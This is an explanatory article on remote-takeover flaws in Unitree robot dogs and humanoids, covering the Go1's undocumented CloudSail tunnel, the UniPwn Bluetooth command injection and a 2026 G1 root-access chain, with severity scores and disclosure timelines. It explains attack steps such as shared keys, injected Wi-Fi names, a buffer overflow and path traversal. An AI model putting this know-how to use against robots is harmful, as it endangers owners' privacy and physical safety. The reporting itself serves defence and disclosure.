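# Security flaws in commercial robots that allow remote takeover

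## How is a commercial robot connected, and what counts as taking it over?

A robot dog, humanoid or robot vacuum cleaner sold today contains at least one ordinary computer that exchanges messages with a phone app, a home or office network and usually the manufacturer's servers. Each of these links can let in an outsider if its designers made a mistake. Since 2025 researchers have found such mistakes in several products, including household vacuum cleaners and the robot dogs and humanoids of the Chinese company Unitree. In the worst cases, an outsider could watch through the robot's camera, steer it or replace its software.

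Takeover means that someone the owner has not authorised controls a robot's movement, sensors or software. This ranges from a neighbour who can make a robot dog sit down to an intruder who can rewrite everything the machine does. Telling these cases apart requires some idea of how the robot is connected. Unitree's Go2, a robot dog with 12 joint motors according to the company, and its G1, a humanoid, are good examples because Unitree publishes developer documentation and outside researchers have examined both robots.

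### A computer with motors

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes robots as "networks of networks", in which sensors send data to computers, computers drive motors, and the motors send readings back. Mayoral-Vilches, of the security firm Alias Robotics, opened a Unitree G1 humanoid and found an eight-core processor, memory, flash storage and a Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module, much like the parts in a tablet. The robot runs Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, and 22 background programs. One controls walking and balance, another estimates the robot's posture, and others handle speech, Bluetooth and software updates. The education version of the G1 has a second computer for the customer's programs, while Unitree reserves the first for its own motion software.

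Linux has an administrator account called root, which has unrestricted control of the operating system. Anyone with root access can read any file, switch on any sensor, and alter or delete any program, including the one that keeps the robot upright.

### From the phone to the joint

Before an owner can steer a Unitree robot with the joystick in the phone app, the robot must be on a network, but it has no keyboard for typing a Wi-Fi password. A phone therefore sends it the Wi-Fi name and password during set-up, a step called provisioning. In this case the phone uses Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE), a short-range radio link. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the exchange on the Go2 in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*. The app first sends a fixed, encrypted greeting, and the robot replies with its software version. The app then requests the serial number and sends the network name, the password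 and a country code. Finally, the robot reports whether it joined the network.

Next the app links the robot to a user account by sending the serial number to Unitree's cloud service. If the server has no owner on file for that number, it accepts the claim. Engineers call this trust on first use, and it assumes that the first person to complete the Bluetooth exchange is the buyer.

Once the robot is on the network, the phone can open the connection used to drive it. This connection uses WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in web browsers. Unitree's *System architecture diagram* for the G1 shows WebRTC as the main data pipeline, carrying sound, video, laser-scanner measurements and the robot's state from the robot, and control instructions to it. The phone and robot may share a Wi-Fi network, or the phone may join the robot's own hotspot, which *Unitree Explore App*, a set of notes on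 one G1, describes as the default.

When an owner is away from home, the phone and robot are behind different routers and can't find each other on their own. They connect with the help of a message broker, a cloud server that passes messages between robots, phone apps and the maker. Unitree's broker uses MQTT, a lightweight protocol common in household devices. On the G1, the broker handles fault monitoring and upgrades, and it relays the contact details that two machines need before a WebRTC call can start. The call then runs directly between phone and robot where possible, and through a relay server otherwise. Weston Robot's distributor guide, *Go2 Robot Dog*, sorts the connection modes into "near" and "far". Driving the robot over a shared Wi-Fi network is free, while driving it from a different Wi-Fi network uses paid data credit, of which a new Go2 comes with 120 yuan. The other way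 to reach the robot from afar is through a mobile-phone SIM card in the robot.

Before the joystick command reaches a motor, a bridge program on the robot takes it from the WebRTC link and places it on the internal message bus, the shared channel over which the robot's programs exchange data. The bus follows a standard called DDS. According to Unitree, programs use the bus in two ways. They publish continuous streams that other programs subscribe to, or they send a single request and wait for a response.

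At this stage, the command sent over the bus sets the robot's forward, sideways and rotational speed. According to Unitree's *High-level motion service interface*, the command lasts one second by default, after which the robot stops unless a new one arrives. One version of the command automatically limits the speed to an allowed range. The built-in motion controller then works out what every joint has to do. This calculation has to happen on board because balancing requires fast, frequent corrections. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a survey of the field, puts a four-legged robot's balancing loop at 100 to 1,000 cycles per second and says a 50-millisecond delay can make the robot miss a step on the stairs. The last message in the chain goes to the motors. Unitree's documentation for the G1 shows that this message contains a target position, velocity and torque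 for each joint, as well as stiffness and damping values.

If an intruder can send only speed commands, the robot's built-in controller still keeps it balanced and limits its speed. But Unitree also lets developers enter a debugging mode, which shuts the controller down completely, and send commands directly to the joints. An intruder who can do the same is not restricted by any of the controller's protections.

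Two further channels do not use the joystick command. One is over-the-air updates, which are new software that the maker sends to the robot through the network. On the G1, an update program on the robot receives them with the broker's help. This is arguably the most powerful channel, because an update replaces the robot's own programs, so anyone who can send one that the robot accepts needs no other flaw to take over the robot.

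The other is the remote-support tunnel. A home router normally blocks connections opened from outside the network but allows those opened from inside. With a tunnel, a device inside the network opens the connection, and an outsider then uses it to reach that device or others on the network. Support technicians use tunnels to repair machines they cannot visit. Unitree's older robot dog, the Go1, came with a tunnel that its owners did not know about.

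Sabouri points out that authentication at one layer does not automatically extend to the next. Even if the cloud service carefully checks an owner's login, the bus behind it may accept messages from any machine that can reach it.

### Four measures of a takeover

Reach is the distance from which an attack works. Some attacks require touching the robot, coming within Bluetooth range or joining the same local network, while others work from anywhere on the internet. An attacker can sometimes use one kind of access to gain another. Huang and colleagues found that the Go2's provisioning exposes the Wi-Fi password to anyone who has extracted the encryption key from the app, so an attacker within Bluetooth range can then join the local network. Someone on another continent can also attack over the local network if they already control a laptop in the same house.

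The depth of a takeover is how much the attacker can do after getting in. The shallowest level is reading data, which can include live camera video, microphone audio and a map of the rooms. Giving ordinary movement commands is deeper, and root access is deeper still. On a robot with two computers, root access to one doesn't automatically give root access to the other. But access to one can be enough to move the robot, since Unitree designed the G1's bus so that a program on the customer's computer can command the joints.

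Scale is the number of robots an attacker can take over, and it depends heavily on what the robots have in common. Every copy of the Go2 app that Huang and colleagues describe contains the same encryption key, so extracting it once is enough for all units. Sabouri contrasts Unitree's fleet-wide credentials with Spot, the robot dog made by the American company Boston Dynamics, which has separate keys for each device. An attacker with a shared Bluetooth key must still get close to each robot, unless the flaw is wormable, meaning that one infected robot can infect the next without human help. An attacker who exploits a mistake in a central broker doesn't need to be nearby, because the broker already links every connected robot in the fleet, meaning all the robots that share the service.

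Persistence is how long the attacker's control lasts. A restart clears anything that exists only in working memory, but not changes to stored files, which an update may or may not overwrite. If the attacker has altered the update program, the maker's fix may never be installed.

The depth and persistence of a takeover vary independently of its range and the number of robots it reaches. Huang and colleagues copied the Go2's entire system storage through a USB port without a password, and report that the same port accepts altered system images. This is about as deep and lasting as a takeover gets, but the attacker needs a cable and must attack robots one at a time. An intruder who could only watch through the cameras, but on every robot at once, would have shallow access to many robots.

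### Who might be in control

An outsider has no access at first and needs a flaw or a stolen token or API key (digital credentials that a server accepts as proof of identity). The manufacturer already has access because it runs the broker, approves updates and usually holds the keys to any support tunnel. A government can look for flaws as an outsider would, or compel a manufacturer within its jurisdiction to use its existing access. A thief who steals the manufacturer's credentials gains the manufacturer's access.

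A channel can be a feature or a security flaw, depending on whether the person sending messages over it has the owner's permission. The internal bus is the clearest example. Unitree advertises to developers that their own programs can publish messages on it and move every joint in the robot's body, which is a reason for a university laboratory to buy the robot. The public vulnerability record for the Go2 lists the missing access check on its bus as a security defect.

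The manufacturer's permission is harder to define. An owner who accepts an update has authorised that update, but it is unclear whether they have also authorised every future update, or a stream of telemetry (data about the robot's state or surroundings that goes to outside servers). Unitree writes that the G1 connects to the cloud "only after user authorization" and that the operating data it collects there do not involve privacy. Mayoral-Vilches observed persistent connections that sent out the robot's state and sensor data without explicit consent. Readers would disagree about whether tapping "I agree" during set-up counts as authorisation. The sensible test is probably whether the owner knew of the channel and could refuse it. An undocumented tunnel fails that test even if its maker meant no harm.

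### CVE numbers and severity scores

When researchers disclose a flaw, it usually receives a CVE number, a public identifier made up of a year and a serial number. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has a page for each number. Most pages give a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the non-profit FIRST maintains. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated high, and scores of 9.0 or above are rated critical.

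NVD's *CVE-2026-27509 Detail*, a typical record from February 2026, describes a flaw involving the unprotected bus on several versions of the Go2's software. An attacker on the same network can join the bus without credentials and send the robot program code, which the robot stores and links to a button on the handheld controller. When someone presses that button, the code runs as root, and the link survives a restart. VulnCheck, a security company, scored the flaw 8.5.

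INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists an August 2026 flaw in the education version of the G1. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* describes a chain of three weaknesses that ends in root access. The first is a bridge between the WebRTC link and the bus that requires no login. The flaw scores 8.7, which is 0.2 more than the Go2 flaw. Ten of the eleven judgements behind each rating are identical, and the whole difference comes from the Go2 attack having to wait for a person to press a button.

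| Flaw | Reach | Depth | Scale | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 storage access over USB (Huang and colleagues) | Touch | Full control of stored software | One robot at a time | Lasting, if the attacker writes an altered system image |
| Go2 bus, CVE-2026-27509 | Local network | Root, after a button press | No figure | Survives a restart |
| G1 EDU chain, CVE-2026-76639 | Local network | Root | No figure | Not stated |

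Severity scores capture reach and depth fairly well, though FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) puts Bluetooth range and the local network into one category, "adjacent". None of the eleven judgements behind the score covers persistence. A flaw can also score very high because little is known about it. Under the rules in NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a flaw gets a 10.0 if the maker releases no details, because NVD assumes the worst case.

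FIRST deliberately leaves the number of affected customers out of the scoring system, so a flaw rated 8.5 would get the same score whether the maker had sold forty robots or forty thousand. In its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), FIRST states that the basic score "should not be used alone to assess risk". The closest thing to a measure of scale is an optional label, "Automatable", for flaws that an attacker can exploit automatically across many targets. The security company Sysdig notes that the label doesn't affect the score, and VulnCheck left it blank for both Unitree flaws.

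## What was the hidden tunnel in the Unitree Go1, and who could use it?

The tunnel in Unitree's older robot dog, the Go1, is recorded as CVE-2025-2894 and has a severity score of 6.6. The local-network flaws in the Go2 and G1 score higher, at 8.5 and 8.7, even though the Go1's tunnel worked from anywhere on the internet and a single API key worked for every Go1 that was online.

Unitree released the Go1 in 2021 and discontinued it about two years before the tunnel became widely known. CyberInsider lists three versions, from the $2,500 Air to the $8,500 Edu for research institutions, all with the same tunnel software. The US Marine Corps tested an armed Go1 in 2023, according to heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover*. Part of the robot's control runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer running Linux.

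Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reports that security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found the tunnel while tinkering with their own Go1s. They had earlier exposed flaws in DJI drones. On the Go1's Raspberry Pi, they found a client program for CloudSail, a commercial service that companies mainly use to control industrial equipment and connected devices that are otherwise hard to reach.

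Such a program is not suspicious in itself, but owners did not know about this one. *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the advisory from Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), which assigned the CVE number, states that none of the documentation supplied with the robot mentioned the tunnel and that Unitree did not ask owners to opt in or out. Unitree rejects the word "backdoor", but an undocumented way into a device that bypasses its owner's consent is one, whether or not anyone meant it for abuse.

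### How the tunnel crossed the firewall

All the devices in a house share one public internet address, so a home router delivers an incoming message only if it has a record of which device opened the connection. It blocks connections started from outside because it has no such record for them. University firewalls usually apply a similar rule on purpose.

The Go1 got past this obstacle by starting the connection itself. Its Raspberry Pi launched the CloudSail client at every boot. Once the client detected an internet connection, it became active and connected out to the CloudSail service. To the router, this looked much like a laptop opening a web page. From then on, the service listed the robot as a connected device, and the robot waited for instructions.

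Someone with a valid API key could ask the service for that list, choose a robot and request a tunnel to one of the programs running on it. The documentation of RPort, a legitimate tool for managing computers remotely, describes how such a request works. Clients stay on standby until an administrator asks the server to connect one of them. The server then opens a port, a numbered endpoint for network traffic, and forwards whatever arrives there to a chosen port on the client.

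RPort sends this traffic through its server, whereas CloudSail, a peer-to-peer service, tries to connect the two ends directly. The usual technique is hole punching, in which a central service sends each machine the other's public address and both machines send messages out at about the same time. Each router then treats the incoming messages as replies to its own device's outgoing ones and lets them through. The owner does not have to change any router settings, and nothing appears on the robot.

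### What the key and the password allowed

Makris and Finisterre recovered a working API key that let them list all connected devices with their internet addresses and open a tunnel to any that were active. The tunnel gave access to the robot's web interface and live camera streams, neither of which required a login. The robot's designers had apparently assumed that only people on the owner's network could reach these pages, but the tunnel let outsiders reach them too.

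Axios writes that anyone who came across the service's public web interface could see where the robots were, but it doesn't mention the key, which was necessary according to both AHA! and the CVE record. Nothing besides the key prevented people on the internet from accessing the camera.

Every Go1 also came with the same well-known username and password for SSH, the standard way to log in to a Linux computer remotely. An intruder using the tunnel could log in to the Raspberry Pi with them, and AHA!'s instructions for removing the tunnel show that this login is enough to get root access there. The intruder could then read files, install programs or change what the robot did at start-up.

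The tunnel gave access to the cameras and controls even without the shared password. The password alone would have helped only someone already on the same network. With both, a person on another continent could get root access to a computer inside the owner's home or laboratory.

An intruder on the Raspberry Pi could also contact any machine that the robot could contact. In a university laboratory, these might include workstations, file servers and other robots. A firewall at the edge of the network does not normally inspect traffic between devices inside it. How far the intruder got would depend on the passwords on those machines and on whether the administrators had put the robot on a separate part of the network. The risk to other machines is a fairly safe inference, but neither Makris nor Finisterre reported entering a university's other systems.

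### 1,919 robots, two of them active

Data from CloudSail showed that 1,919 devices had connected to the service at some point, but only two were still active when the researchers looked. These figures come from the researchers' report, *Unitree Go1: Who is speaking to my dog?*, as described in SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*.

Most of the connections came from Chinese internet addresses. Others came from academic and company networks outside China, and CyberInsider names the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo. A few robots connected through the satellite service Starlink, which suggests their owners used them in vehicles or remote places.

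On the day they checked, the researchers could have seized two robots. The figure of 1,919 covers every robot that ever connected, so it is an upper limit on how many a key holder could have reached over the years. The number online at any one moment must usually have been much smaller, and none of the published figures gives the peak. The university names show that a Go1 once connected from those networks, but not that anyone accessed one. Axios says only that these robots "could have been vulnerable at some point".

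The researchers demonstrated something narrower still. Axios reports that they tested the flaw on each other's robots. SecurityWeek reports that they reached the web interface and cameras of active clients, but does not say who owned them. The two active robots may have been the researchers' own. Either way, the attack worked on real Go1s over the real service, and Unitree later reproduced it.

### From a suspicion to a revoked key

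Unitree says it launched the tunnel service on October 19, 2021. The researchers first told the company about their concerns on December 2, 2023, when they wrote on Twitter that they suspected a backdoor but had not confirmed it. They published their findings on Twitter, GitHub and LinkedIn on March 21, 2025, and emailed Unitree the next day. Researchers usually warn the maker privately and give it time to fix the problem before they publish.

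According to AHA!'s timeline, Unitree silently fixed the problem on March 23, two days after publication, by invalidating the key. Unitree dates the change to March 24, and the time difference between China and the United States may explain the gap. AHA! announced the CVE number on March 27, after a demonstration at one of its meetings. Unitree says it shut down the whole tunnel service on March 29. gmt8press' *Yushu Technology responded that the robot dog Go1 has a backdoor vulnerability* (2025), which uses the company's Chinese name, gives the same dates as Unitree because it takes them from the company.

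Two days is a fast response, but heise online's complaint that Unitree reacted more than a year late is also fair. The company received a vague warning in 2023 and acted only after the details became public.

The service now refuses requests that carry the revoked key, but the client on each robot still starts at boot and tries to connect. AHA! points out that the problem would return if Unitree issued another valid key. Shutting down the service is a stronger measure because it leaves the client with nothing to connect to, but the company can reverse that too, and owners have no say in it.

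| Measure | Who can take it | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking the key | Unitree or the tunnel provider | Requests made with that key | A client that would obey a new key |
| Shutting down the service | Unitree or the tunnel provider | All tunnels through the service | The client, which still starts at boot |
| Removing the client | The owner | CloudSail tunnels, whoever holds a key | The shared password, for anyone on the same network |
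| Changing the password | The owner | Logins with the known password | The tunnel, and a robot that may malfunction |

To remove the client, the owner has to log in to the Raspberry Pi, disable the background service and move the folder the robot starts it from. Someone used to Linux can do this in a few minutes, but it is probably too difficult for many people who bought the robot as a companion. Changing the password stops the robot from working properly, heise online warns, because some of the Go1's own scripts contain the old one. CyberInsider still recommends changing the password.

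None of these measures would remove a program that an intruder had already installed. Makris and Finisterre therefore advised owners to take the robot off the network permanently and to search their logs for signs of a break-in. CyberInsider suggests checking firewall records for connections to CloudSail. Such a connection does not prove that anyone used the tunnel, because the robot contacted CloudSail routinely.

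### Why the score is only medium

The sources disagree about how serious the flaw was. AHA!'s advisory gives a tentative score of 6.1, the CVE record gives 6.6, and Axios calls the flaw "critical", which would mean at least 9.0. NVD's *CVE-2025-2894 Detail*, last changed in January 2026, does not include NVD's own assessment.

The first disagreement is probably a mistake, since AHA! supplied both numbers and based them on identical judgements. AHA! used version 3.1 of the scoring system, which scores a flaw of this type by adding a number for how easily an attacker gets in to a number for how much harm follows. GCVE's *Unitree Go1 Robot Dog Backdoor Control Channel* (2025), which reproduces the full record, lists these as 0.7 and 5.9, which add up to 6.6.

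The harm score is the maximum for this type of flaw because an intruder could read and alter the robot's data and disable the robot. The score for ease of entry is very low, out of a possible 3.9, because AHA! rated the attack as complex and assumed that the attacker already had high privileges, which presumably means the key. If the attacker needed no privileges, the same formula would give an overall score of 8.1. AHA!'s assumption would suit a key that only Unitree and its provider held, but it seems much too generous now that two outsiders have recovered one.

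The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added its own assessment to the record. It judged the technical impact "total", noted that a proof of concept existed, and marked the attack as not automatable. The last label makes sense for an attacker who has not found a key. But Makris and Finisterre had one, and they wrote a tool that could open a tunnel to any active robot. A program could have used the same method to open tunnels to every robot on the list.

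The tunnel had the widest possible reach, since an attacker could be anywhere with an internet connection. Its depth ranged from viewing camera images and driving the robot to root access on the Raspberry Pi, which controlled part of the robot. In scale, one key gave access to every Go1 that was online at the time. The tunnel was also persistent. It came back after each restart until Unitree acted, and an intruder who had used the shared password could have left programs on the robot that remained after the key stopped working.

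The record also understates which robots were affected. It lists only one software version, whose label begins with a date in May 2022, and marks all others as unaffected by default. But CyberInsider reports the same tunnel on all three models, and Unitree says the whole Go1 series was involved. The single entry more likely reflects the robot the researchers examined than a finding that the others were safe.

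### Unitree's reply

TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot* prints the statement that Unitree issued around the start of April 2025. After reproducing the attack, the company confirmed the central finding that someone with the key could operate a customer's robot, watch its video and modify its programs. It disputed who was to blame, how much was exposed and whether the tunnel was a backdoor.

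Unitree says that hackers illegally obtained the management key. The tunnel provider had issued, stored and checked this key, so Unitree argues that its loss had nothing to do with Unitree's own security. CyberInsider says only that the researchers "recovered" the key during work that included taking the robot's software apart, so the theft is unproven. Even a proven theft would not excuse much, because Unitree put the client on the robots, set it to start at boot and shipped every robot with the same password.

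The theft also doesn't change what the rightful key holder could do. The CVE record lists the manufacturer first among those able to take complete control of a Go1. Unitree's explanation suggests that the provider that issues and checks the keys may also be able to, since it can presumably use them.

Sources name the provider differently. SecurityWeek and CyberInsider name Zhexi Technology, AHA! names Oray, and Unitree names "Zexi Cloud", since acquired by Shanghai Beirui. These accounts are consistent, because Zhexi and Zexi are evidently two spellings of one name, and Oray's *关于贝锐* ("About Beirui") shows that Oray and Shanghai Beirui are the same company. Access to the robots may therefore have passed to Oray when it bought the service, without Go1 owners hearing of it.

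Unitree says that very few robots were online, which fits the researchers' count of two. It adds that the Go1 is offline unless the customer connects it. This is true but misleading, because once an owner connected a Go1 to Wi-Fi, the tunnel also connected automatically, without the owner's permission.

The company disputes the word "backdoor" on grounds of concealment and intent. It says it hid nothing because anyone could log in with the default password and find the tunnel's files, and a service agreement on its tunnel website described the risks. But owners who had no reason to look in a system folder would not have learned of the tunnel from those files. According to CyberInsider, the website was in Chinese and defunct at the time of the disclosure. A reader commented below the article that the site later worked again, with terms for what seemed to be an experimental service and a payment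 page restricted by region. Such terms could at best inform people who signed up for remote control, but the robots of people who never signed up also connected.

Unitree's stated reason for the tunnel, to demonstrate remote control to customers, is more believable. The payment page fits an unfinished product, as do the remains of an older, inactive tunnel program that the researchers found on the robot. Makris told Axios that he could not say whether the tunnel was deliberate surveillance or "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming".

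The statement also calls this kind of remote control a common feature of robots on the market. The point has some merit. Oray claims more than 1.2 million business customers, so remote access is an ordinary product, and owners who want to drive a robot from another city need some such channel. Sims's *Your Yarbo lawnmower is a backdoor into your Wi-Fi network* reports that Makris later found preinstalled remote access in Yarbo's robot lawnmowers, along with one root password for all units. This is evidence that other makers do the same, but it doesn't answer the researchers' objection that the user should decide whether to switch on such a channel.

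Unitree says that the Go2, B2, H1 and G1 never used this tunnel and have "a more secure upgraded version" instead. So far, the evidence is consistent with the claim that they never used it. Huang and colleagues audited the Go2 and listed ten critical flaws, and a CloudSail tunnel was not among them. The claim of better security is much harder to accept, because one of those flaws lets an attacker claim a robot that has been reset and another lets an attacker cancel the rightful owner's registration. Sabouri concludes that Unitree did not carry security improvements consistently from one generation to the next. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that Makris and Finisterre were writing to Unitree again in May 2025, within two months of the statement, about a Bluetooth flaw in the newer models.

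## How could Unitree robots be taken over by Bluetooth?

In May 2025, Makris and Finisterre reported a flaw in how Unitree robots set up Wi-Fi over Bluetooth. An attacker within Bluetooth range could send a Wi-Fi name with a command hidden in it, and the robot would run the command with root access. The researchers named the attack UniPwn and published it on September 20, 2025. It worked on Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. Unitree later gave each G1 its own encryption key, but in 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, found a new way to get root access to the G1 over Bluetooth.

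### How UniPwn worked

Unitree deliberately left the Bluetooth interface open to nearby phones and relied on encryption and a short handshake to keep strangers out. *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis* (Makris and Finisterre, 2025) explains why neither kept them out.

The robots encrypt their Bluetooth messages with AES, a standard cipher that uses one key to both encrypt and decrypt a message. AES itself is sound, but Unitree put the same key in every affected robot, not just the Go2.

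In the handshake, the robot decrypts the sender's first message and checks whether it contains a fixed word, which is also the same for every robot. If it does, the robot treats the sender as an authenticated user from then on. This check proves only that the sender has the key. IEEE RAS reports that Makris posted the key on X in July, so anyone could have it by the time the researchers published the full attack.

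An authenticated sender can then go through the usual set-up messages, one of which tells the robot whether to join a network or create its own hotspot. The last message, the country code, makes the robot restart its Wi-Fi. To do this, the robot inserts the network name and password into a command that the operating system runs with root access. The robot's software does not check the name or password for characters that have a special meaning in a command, such as a quotation mark that ends a piece of text. If a network name contains the right characters, the system takes the first part as the name and runs the rest as a separate command, which is known as command injection.

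Unitree made the same mistake in two scripts, one for joining a network and one for creating a hotspot. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) covers the first and notes that Unitree could fix either script and leave the other vulnerable. CVE-2025-60017 covers the hotspot script, and CVE-2025-60250 and CVE-2025-60251 cover the shared key and the handshake.

Each of these mistakes would have done much less damage without the others. If the robot had handled Wi-Fi names safely, an attacker with the shared key could still have read the owner's Wi-Fi password during set-up or moved the robot to another network, but would have needed another flaw to run programs on it. If every robot had had its own secret key, the weak handshake would hardly have mattered, because an attacker without that key could not have encrypted the word correctly.

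The command injection alone would mainly have let owners get root access to their own robots, which some of them want. AHA! still counts it as a flaw, because permission to change the Wi-Fi settings should not include control of the whole operating system. Makris noticed the injection on April 14, 2025, and Konstantin Severov, who worked with the pair, got it to work on April 25. Makris then found the shared key and the weak handshake, which made it possible to use the injection against other people's robots.

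AHA! lists tests on Go2 firmware from 1.0.19 to 1.1.8 and on G1 firmware up to 1.4.4. The case for including the B2 and H1 is based at least partly on shared code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) reports that all Unitree models use firmware from the same codebase, with one main branch for the G1 and another for the Go2.

AHA! put the severity of CVE-2025-35027 at 7.3, which is probably too low. It assumed that the attacker already has an ordinary user's privileges, although it calls this assumption "somewhat misleading" because the authentication is so easy to bypass. It also assumed that the attack cannot interrupt the robot's operation, but the researchers' published example reboots the robot. Correcting both assumptions in the same formula gives 8.8.

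### Four months of emails

Accounts differ on when the disclosure began. BeyondMachines' *Command Injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree Robots* dates the first attempts to April but then gives May 14. According to the researchers' own log, Makris found the flaw on April 14 and Finisterre first contacted Unitree on May 14. AHA! and IEEE RAS also give May for the first contact.

Unitree apparently had no address for security reports at the time, so Finisterre tried LinkedIn, a public post on the code-sharing site GitHub, and an email to a long list of sales, marketing and personnel addresses. The company answered quickly, raised the possibility of a future bounty programme (payments to people who report flaws), and created a security address about two weeks later. But it turned down an in-person demonstration and would not lend the researchers a robot. In June it referred them to a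 patch it had put online in April for the Go1's tunnel, then asked for more time.

On July 20 Unitree acknowledged that the G1 had known vulnerabilities but wrote that repairs would require "full system iteration taking quarters or years". The researchers heard nothing after July 25. Makris also tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2. He told IEEE RAS that the police ignored his message.

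The log covers only the researchers' side, and their summary of it is harsher than the entries. They write that Unitree provided no acknowledgement and no timeline, but the July 20 entry records an acknowledgement and a very loose timeline. The log includes no date on which they sent Unitree the technical details. Posting the key in July helped potential attackers while the robots were still vulnerable. But Unitree had known since May that two people who had already found one serious flaw in its products were offering to show it another, and it declined to look. Makris has since decided to publish any further Unitree flaws without telling the company first.

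Unitree responded on LinkedIn and X on September 29, nine days after publication. It said that users had discovered "security vulnerabilities and network-related issues" and that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would distribute them soon. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) reported that most of the vulnerabilities had been fixed, but owners had not yet received the fixes. AHA! confirmed on October 7 that Unitree's recent updates did not address the command injection.

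The July estimate of "quarters or years" is hard to reconcile with the September statement that the work was mostly finished, but perhaps the two refer to different work. Checking a Wi-Fi name for dangerous characters is a small change to a script, while giving every robot its own key means changing the robot, the phone app and the cloud service together.

In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to disable Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. Disabling Bluetooth would stop the attack, but many owners may be unable to do it. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE RAS. An isolated network does not stop an attack over Bluetooth, but it limits what the attacker can reach afterwards.

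### What Unitree later repaired

The best evidence that Unitree fixed the G1 is indirect and comes from Laflamme's attack. The attack affects firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, according to the Russian magazine Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) ("Bugs in Unitree G1 EDU robots allow root access"). The last G1 version that AHA! lists as tested for UniPwn is 1.4.4. Laflamme had to obtain a separate key for each robot, so Unitree had replaced the shared Bluetooth key, apparently by version 1.4.5. He also needed a much more complicated flaw to run commands over Bluetooth, so Unitree had probably fixed the simple command injection too.

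There is less evidence about the robot dogs. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, May 2026) describes an investigation in which the video maker Benn Jordan ran commands on a Unitree dog through the Wi-Fi password. The demonstration is good evidence that someone could still exploit a robot dog this way almost eight months after publication, but it doesn't show whether Unitree had issued a fix by then, because Jordan's robot may have had old firmware.

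### Individual keys that any account could get

Laflamme spent about three months examining the G1 EDU, the education version of Unitree's humanoid. He published his results on August 27, 2026, in the write-up *UniBLEed: Unauthenticated Root RCE on Any Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Within Bluetooth Range*. RCE, or remote code execution, means running one's own program on someone else's machine.

The word "any" in the title is broader than Laflamme's tests support. He reproduced the flaws on four robots, and Хакер lists the affected hardware as revision V1.0 of the G1 EDU. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that Unitree sells the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models and that nobody has confirmed the flaws in its other robots.

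In the newer design, each robot has its own AES key, which the owner's phone must obtain before it can change the Wi-Fi settings. The phone requests the key over Bluetooth, and the robot sends it encrypted with an RSA public key. Only the matching private key can decrypt it, and only Unitree's cloud service has that private key. The phone app therefore forwards the encrypted AES key to the cloud service, which decrypts it and sends it back.

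The robot sends the locked package to any device that requests it, without Bluetooth pairing. This would be acceptable if the cloud service unlocked the package only for the robot's owner, but the service checked only that the request came from a valid Unitree account. A free account was enough, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026). A stranger near a G1 could request its package, have Unitree's server unlock it, and receive the key.

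The design relied on a single check on the server, and Unitree had left that check out. Laflamme found that the key is also used beyond Bluetooth, to protect the messages that set up the WebRTC call for driving the robot.

### From the key to root access

With the key, Laflamme could change the robot's Wi-Fi settings. If the password is too long, the set-up script falls back to copying it into a settings file without neutralising special characters. Laflamme used this to make the robot join a hotspot he controlled. UniPwn exploited a similar mistake by Unitree, but in that case the text ran as a command instead of changing the robot's settings.

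To run commands, he exploited a buffer overflow, a type of memory error, in the program that handles Bluetooth. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* traces the error to the code that assembles the network name from several messages. This code has 500 bytes of memory for the name but does not check whether the pieces fit. A longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory, which holds the address of a routine that the program runs when it cleans up. An attacker who replaces that address can make the program run their own command as root.

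The G1 loads the program at a different place in memory each time, so an attacker doesn't know in advance which address to write. Laflamme learned the address through CVE-2026-76639, the local-network flaw with a score of 8.7.

That flaw is also a complete attack on its own. The G1's chatbot accepts uploads of background knowledge and hardly checks the file names. If a name includes a path to another folder, the robot saves the file there, an error known as path traversal. Laflamme placed a file in a folder trusted by a helper program called bashrunner, which then ran it as root. This took five messages on the robot's internal bus and no login. An attacker needs a network connection to the robot, but its own Wi-Fi hotspot is enough, according to *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026). vuln.today's *G1 Edu* lists another weakness in this chain, a fixed encryption key that every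 program on the robot can read. Unitree had removed a fixed key from one part of the system but kept one in another.

Once the G1 joins the attacker's hotspot, the attacker is on the same local network as the robot. The chatbot attack would then presumably give root access without the buffer overflow. If so, fixing only the buffer overflow would still leave a route from Bluetooth to root access.

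Both attacks reached the G1's motion computer, which also controls the camera and speaker, so the separate computer for customers' programs offered no protection. Laflamme warns that an intruder with root access could switch off collision detection on a robot weighing about 90 pounds (41 kg).

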